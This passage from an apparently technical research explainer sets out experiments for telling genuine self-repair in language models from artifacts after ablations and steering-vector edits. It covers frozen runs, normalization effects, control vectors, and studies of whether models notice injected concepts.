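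The training may explain why, since it taught the model to write states one after another without going back to correct any. The edit also imitated the difference between two valid states, so the activations may not have looked unusual. By contrast, the function vectors in the same paper worked only when they were far larger than natural differences.

### What would show that a model detected an intervention?

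In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey requires that a model's report about its internal state not depend on reading its own output. The restarts in Llama 3.3 70B don't meet this condition. To show that the vector itself contributes to restarts, researchers would have to give the model the same off-topic text with and without the vector, and find more restarts with it. They would also need to test control vectors of the same norm, in case any disturbance of that size makes restarts more likely.

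Lindsey ran a related test on Claude Opus 4.1 by inserting an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's answer. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected a vector for "bread" at earlier tokens, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the activations. If steering has a similar effect in Llama, it could make off-topic text seem intended, which would help explain why Llama restarted less often while the vector was active.

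Apart from the general bias toward "yes" described earlier, a model that reports an injection may have detected only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these trials as injected thoughts. Even when "prompt manipulation" was one of the possible answers, they couldn't reliably tell prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might detect an unusual state without identifying its source, so this failure doesn't rule one out.

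Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence, because the vector can directly make the matching word more likely. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, detection rates hardly changed when steering stopped at the end of the prompt, but correct mentions of the concept became much rarer, especially for injections at later layers.

In the state-tracking task, the model would first need a way to report errors. Researchers could train it to flag false states in its written record, then test whether it also flags an internal edit when the record is correct. Flagging the edit would show that the model can notice a wrong state. To show that it noticed an intervention, the model would also have to distinguish the edit from a written mistake.

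A model may detect an injected change even if it doesn't correct for it in its text. In *Latent Introspection*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually answered that no concept had been injected, although the logit lens showed a clear detection signal inside the network. The signal weakened in the final layers, before it could affect the written answer.

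## Which experiments tell repair from artifact?

To find out why an edit seems to fade, an experimenter can repeat the perturbed run, blocking a different possible cause each time. The five steps below work for both ablations and steering vectors.

The experimenter first runs the model without the edit and saves every block's output and every normalization layer's scale at each token position. Writing these values back into another unedited run should leave the output unchanged. Gong and colleagues did this with the LayerNorm values of GPT-2 small and reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

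### Step 1: Record several measures together

In this step the experimenter holds only the text fixed and lets all later layers respond. At each later layer and token position, they record the clean stream's length, along with the deviation's total length, relative length and raw projection on the injected direction. At the output, they record how much the right answer's lead over a rival token changes and the KL divergence from the clean prediction. They compute lengths for each token before averaging, so that opposite deviations don't cancel.

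If the deviation's total length stays constant, a fall in its relative length suggests dilution, and a fall in its projection suggests redirection. A deviation that shrinks at the edited token and grows at others has probably moved through attention. If the total length falls across all positions together, later layers have cancelled some of the deviation, unless the model normalizes the stream itself. The output measures are still needed to tell whether the answer has recovered.

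### Step 2: Freeze the later updates

In a frozen-update run, the experimenter holds every later block's output at its clean value. For the output measures, they also hold the scale of the final normalization at its clean value. The edit then reaches the logits only through the skip connections, which isolates the part of the steered logits that Taimeskhanov and colleagues separate from the rest. For the internal measures in a pre-norm model, the experimenter can skip the new run and add the injected vector to the saved clean stream at each layer.

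The result shows how the chosen measure behaves when later layers don't respond to the change. In the earlier dilution example, the cosine rose from 0.894 to 0.992 without any response. If the ordinary run also reaches 0.992, the plot is not evidence of correction. If it reaches 0.998 and the deviation is still at right angles to the clean stream, the deviation is about 2.5 units long instead of 5, so later layers have removed about half of it. In a post-norm model, the deviation decays even with the updates frozen, so only the additional decay in the ordinary run counts as a response.

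This run measures the edit's direct effect on the output. A smaller effect in the ordinary run means something offset part of the direct effect, and a larger one means later layers amplified or used the edit. If the effect is near zero in both runs, the edit may have been too weak, or the unembedding may be insensitive to its direction.

The direct effect is a good baseline only for edits near the end of the network. An early head may work almost entirely through later components, so its direct effect can be close to zero even if the model depends on it. For early edits, the later steps are more informative.

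### Step 3: Freeze the normalization scales

In a frozen-scale run, the later blocks respond freely to the edit, but each normalization layer divides by the scale it used in the clean run. The experimenter takes the same measurements as before. If the edit's effect on the output returns to its size in the frozen-update run, the edit had seemed to fade because it changed the stream's length. Freezing the scales doesn't remove dilution, because the clean scale already grows with the clean stream.

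The final normalization can be tested separately. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head and froze everything after it, once with the final scale free and once with it frozen. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, the logit in the run with the free scale changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2 percent change in scale can therefore look like the repair of more than half the damage. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) makes a similar correction for methods that estimate a component's importance from derivatives, treating the scale as a constant so that rescaling can't make an important component look unimportant.

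Gong and colleagues froze the scale of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small and removed the name movers again. They measured how much more damage removing each remaining head did once the name movers were gone. The known backup heads kept 81 percent of this increase. For the other heads, the average change fell from about zero to slightly negative. So rescaling did not create the backup heads' response, though it had made other heads look more important than they were.

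### Step 4: Hold the suspect at its clean output

The experimenter now repeats the perturbed run with one suspected component, such as an attention head, held at its clean output. Everything else responds freely. If m is the right answer's lead, the component's contribution to the recovery is

m(edit) − m(edit, component held).

A positive value means the component's response offset part of the damage, and a negative value means it added to the damage. Zero is ambiguous, because another component may have taken over when the experimenter held this one fixed.

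A positive value should be compared with the values for other components. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held different sets of eight heads at their clean outputs. Their own method selects heads by how much more their removal matters after the ablation, and holding the eight it selected reduced the lead by 0.90 logits. Random sets reduced it by 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37. But a set chosen by a gradient-based method, which contained none of the known backup heads, reduced it by 1.36. A large value therefore shows that the components' responses matter, but not that the components are dedicated backups. Gong and colleagues also warn against treating these reductions as shares of the total repair.

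A backup head should matter more after the edit than before. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested this on the same task in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) by replacing heads' outputs with those from prompts without a repeated name. Replacing one backup head's output lowered the right name's lead by 0.05 logits in the otherwise clean run, and by 0.31 logits after they had replaced the name movers' outputs. But for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, the two values differed by at most 0.02. Experimenters therefore have to test whether a head acts as a backup under their particular edit, even if it is already known as one.

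Another option is to remove the edit from a component's input instead of holding the component's output fixed. The component can then still respond to changes in other parts of the network. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* used a version of this test when it found, as reported earlier, that attention in the last layer of its Qwen model hardly mattered to a steering vector's effect. A vector added just after the attention block worked about as well as one added before it.

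### Step 5: Transplant what remains

Finally, the experimenter takes the deviation that remains at a late layer of the perturbed run and adds it to a clean run at the same layer. Adding the full deviation at every token position only checks the code, because the clean state plus the deviation is the perturbed state, and the remaining layers must then produce the perturbed run's output.

The test becomes informative when the experimenter transplants parts of the deviation separately. Suppose the full deviation lowers the right answer's lead by 0.8 logits. If the part along the injected direction lowers the lead by 1.9 on its own and the rest raises it by 1.1, later layers have written something that offsets the injection. If the first part lowers the lead by only 0.1 and the rest lowers it by 0.7, the effect has moved into new directions. Transplanting the deviation separately at the edited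 token and at the other tokens shows whether the effect has moved between positions. The subtraction test described earlier does the reverse by removing the injected vector late in a perturbed run.

A transplanted vector can also have no effect because it doesn't align with the unembedding. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* applied the final normalization and unembedding to steering vectors. In three models, the resulting score for the target token correlated with the rise in that token's probability under steering, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84. The paper also measured how strongly the computation after each layer amplifies random vectors whose length is 1 percent of the stream's. A similar measurement, using random vectors as long as the transplanted part, would give a baseline for the transplant.

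### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for an edit to a pre-norm model. The predictions for functional repair and normalization are for an edit with a clear direct effect on the output. General attenuation, in which layers weaken most of what they read, has its own row because it can look like repair.

| Explanation | Ordinary run, all measures | Frozen-update run | Frozen-scale run | Suspect held at clean output | Transplant into a clean run |
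|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional repair | Output effect shrinks; the deviation may shrink or grow | Output effect is larger than in the ordinary run | Most of the recovery remains | Output effect grows more than with comparable components | The rest of the deviation offsets the injected part |
| General attenuation | Total length falls, as it does for control edits | Total length stays constant | Most of the fall remains | Each component makes a small difference | Deviation acts like a shorter copy of the injected vector |
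| Normalization | Edit changes the length of the stream | Output effect is larger than in the ordinary run | Recovery disappears | Little change | Effect grows when the scales stay at their clean values |
| Dilution | Relative length falls; total length doesn't | Relative length falls just as much | No change | No change | Deviation acts like the injected vector |
| Move to other directions or tokens | Projection at the edited token falls; output effect remains | Projection stays constant | Most of the fall remains | Output effect shrinks if the suspect carried it | The rest of the deviation, or other tokens, produce the effect |
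| Edit too weak | Output effect is small from the start | Output effect is small | No change | No change | Effect is small but grows with strength |
| Unread direction | Total length doesn't fall; output hardly changes | Output effect is near zero | No change | No change | Little effect even at moderately higher strength |

Several explanations can be true at once, so an experiment's results may match parts of more than one row. Functional repair and general attenuation are the hardest to tell apart because both move the output toward its clean value, and separating them requires a comparison with control edits.

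### A worked decomposition

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter ablates a late attention head and measures how far the right answer's lead falls.

| Run | Fall in the lead (logits) |
|---|---|
| Updates and scales frozen | 2.0 |
| Ordinary perturbed run | 0.8 |
| Scales frozen | 1.1 |
| Scales frozen, one later head held at its clean output | 1.9 |

The ablation causes a drop of 2.0 logits when everything is frozen but only 0.8 in the ordinary run, so 1.2 logits seem repaired. Freezing the normalization scales increases the drop from 0.8 to 1.1, so normalization accounts for 0.3 of the apparent repair. Also freezing the later head increases the drop to 1.9, so the head accounts for 0.8. The remaining 0.1 is unexplained and may come from other components, possibly from large responses that nearly cancel.

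This split differs from Rushing and Nanda's, which adds up changes in direct effects. Here the head's share includes everything its response causes in later components.

The shares can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the experimenter holds the head first, with the scales free, and the loss rises from 0.8 to 1.4. Freezing the scales then raises it to 1.9. Now the head accounts for 0.6 and normalization for 0.5. The total is still 1.1, but 0.2 logits have moved from the head to normalization. This can happen because the head's response changes the length of the stream, and with it the amount of rescaling. The 0.2 is an interaction that belongs to neither cause alone:

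1.9 − 1.1 − 1.4 + 0.8 = 0.2.

It is better to report all four losses than to choose one order. With ten suspects, however, a complete set would take 1,024 runs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how large such interactions can be. For one of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, replacing the head's output in a clean run gave an importance of 0.29 logits, while restoring its clean output in a run on an altered prompt gave 2.58. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the right name's lead by 3.68 logits, but replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other heads helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it toward the wrong name when the circuit's outputs were replaced.

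They also proved that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network is at most the product of three quantities: the distance the component's output moves, the distance the rest of the stream moves, and the maximum curvature of the later computation. Halving both distances cuts this limit to a quarter or less, while the separate effects fall only by about half, so shares should depend less on order when the edit is small.

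### Frozen runs create unnatural states

In a frozen run, some components respond to the edit while others keep their outputs from the unedited run. Real text might never produce that combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle although both original states were natural. In the paper's experiments with three common kinds of intervention, edited states differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other.

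Grant and colleagues call such a difference harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, and pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave unused. In the worked example, the loss rose by 0.8 logits when the experimenter held the later head fixed. Some of that increase could come from the mismatch disrupting other layers rather than from removing the head's compensation. Freezing the scales has a similar problem when the edit is large. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 30 to a stream of length 10 makes the next block's input 3.2 times its usual length, because the frozen scale doesn't adjust.

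Freezing comparable components shows how much damage the freezing itself does. Smaller edits also help distinguish repair from artifact. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured how much further the lead fell when they also removed a backup head. The average additional fall rose steadily from 0.05 to 0.10 logits, but it did not rise for random heads. An artifact that appears only when a component is missing entirely would not produce this steady increase.

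### Controls for size and direction

Control edits show whether a recovery is specific to the original edit or would follow any disturbance of that size. To match the edits, experimenters first need a common measure of size, usually the injected vector's length divided by the typical length of the residual stream's activations at that layer.

Random directions with the same norm as the real vector control for length, but almost all of them are nearly at right angles to it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that in Qwen3-14B their cosines with it had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Such controls therefore leave out directions that partly resemble the vector. The mirror test described earlier is stricter because its control also matches the projection on a chosen axis.

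Shuffled labels keep the procedure that produced the vector. If the vector is an average difference between paired texts, the experimenter flips the sign of each pair's difference at random and averages again. This should remove the concept, but it often leaves much of the original direction. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i, and u the direction of the real average, with length 1. Luo and colleagues show that the cosine between shuffled and real vectors has a standard deviation of approximately

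A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|),

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. If each difference has length 10 and a component of 6 along u, A is 0.6. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because it shrinks the shuffled vector's component along u and its total length by the same factor.

Luo and colleagues tested this with a vector for sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The real vector shifted the model's choice between two answers by 4.23 logits on average. None of 320 random directions shifted it that much, but four of 320 shuffled vectors did, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with the real vector. By the study's preset threshold, the real vector passed the random control but failed the shuffled one. They therefore recommend reporting how closely the shuffled vectors resemble the original.

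Two vectors of the same length can also disrupt the output by very different amounts. For a small edit cv, the KL divergence is approximately

½ c² vᵀFv,

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the prediction is to each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one vector as for another, the more disruptive vector needs only half the strength to cause the same divergence. Luo and colleagues matched all their vectors in this way, using neutral prompts unrelated to sycophancy.

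Matching edits by KL divergence works for testing whether a steering effect is specific, but it can hide repair. The KL divergence measures disruption after the later layers have responded. If those layers repair one kind of edit especially well, the experimenter has to make that edit stronger to reach the same divergence. Matching edits by their length or by their effect in the frozen-update run is safer for testing repair.

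The experimenter picks the layer, the strength and the suspected component on one set of prompts and tests them on held-out prompts, which helps catch choices that only looked good by chance. In one representative model, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons most selective for a concept separated it from other text by about six standard deviations on the examples used to choose them, but by only about two on new ones.

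### Two studies that applied these controls

Wu and colleagues used the controls to test whether larger models are easier to steer. Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones appeared easier to steer under the usual method, which used a raw coefficient, a fixed layer, and the probability of the target concept's first token. But the raw vector's length varied from 12 to 27 percent of the stream's length across models, with no consistent relation to size. Correcting just the dose, the measure of success, or the choice of layer and strength removed the significant trend.

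Steering still worked under the controls. For a concept to pass, its vector had to favour the intended words over those of a control concept, the control concept's vector had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. With a fixed layer and strength, 25 to 88 percent of concepts passed, depending on the model. When Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, 71 to 100 percent passed, although the two analyses are not strictly comparable. The estimated effect still rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The controls therefore removed the evidence for a trend with size but did not rule one out.

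Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters toward or away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Raj chose each layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested them unchanged on new questions. The strength could not reduce accuracy on three standard benchmarks by more than a set limit. Across 109 settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124 on the new questions, compared with 0.125 on the original ones.

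Random vectors, shuffled vectors and random vectors with matched disruption all had average effects near zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random vector is about as likely to push toward an answer as away from it, and these effects cancel in the average. Comparing each real vector with the strongest of its controls is more informative. The table combines Raj's results for the four models.

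| Control | Settings where the real vector exceeded the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|
| Random, same length | 105 of 109 (96%) |
| Random, same output disruption | 92 of 109 (84%) |
| Shuffled labels | 79 of 109 (72%) |

Most effects survived, but fewer did under the stricter controls. Raj used only 20 vectors per control in each setting, so the 97.5th percentile is a rough threshold.

Testing on new questions made a much larger difference to the claim that steering leaves other abilities intact. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings kept both the steering effect and the benchmark accuracy on new questions, compared with 40 of 55 with a limit of three points. The settings with the three-point limit also lowered accuracy on a separate set of mathematics problems by an average of 10 points. A model can therefore return to normal on one measure and still be impaired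 on others, so experiments that claim to show repair should also test the model on unrelated prompts.

Both studies tested whether the effect of steering depends on the chosen vector, not whether later layers undo it. To study repair, researchers would have to apply the same controls to the amount recovered.

### The minimum evidence for three claims

To claim that a deviation shrank, an experimenter has to show that its total length, summed over all token positions it could have reached, fell in absolute units. A cosine, a probe reading or a projection onto one direction is not enough to show this. If the model normalizes the residual stream itself, the length must also fall by more than it does in a run where the layers' updates are frozen.

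Showing that later layers opposed the deviation requires a positive opposing fraction, measured between the same layers in the clean and perturbed runs. The deviation doesn't have to get shorter. Showing that those layers oppose this edit in particular also requires a larger fraction than for norm-matched controls.

To claim that the model repaired itself, the experimenter must show that the later response reduces the edit's effect on the output, and still does so when the normalization scales are frozen. Holding a named component or group at its clean output should remove more of the recovery than holding comparable components does. Control edits with the same initial effect should recover less. All of these results should hold on prompts not used to choose the component. The other two claims are not necessary for this one, and even together they would not prove it.
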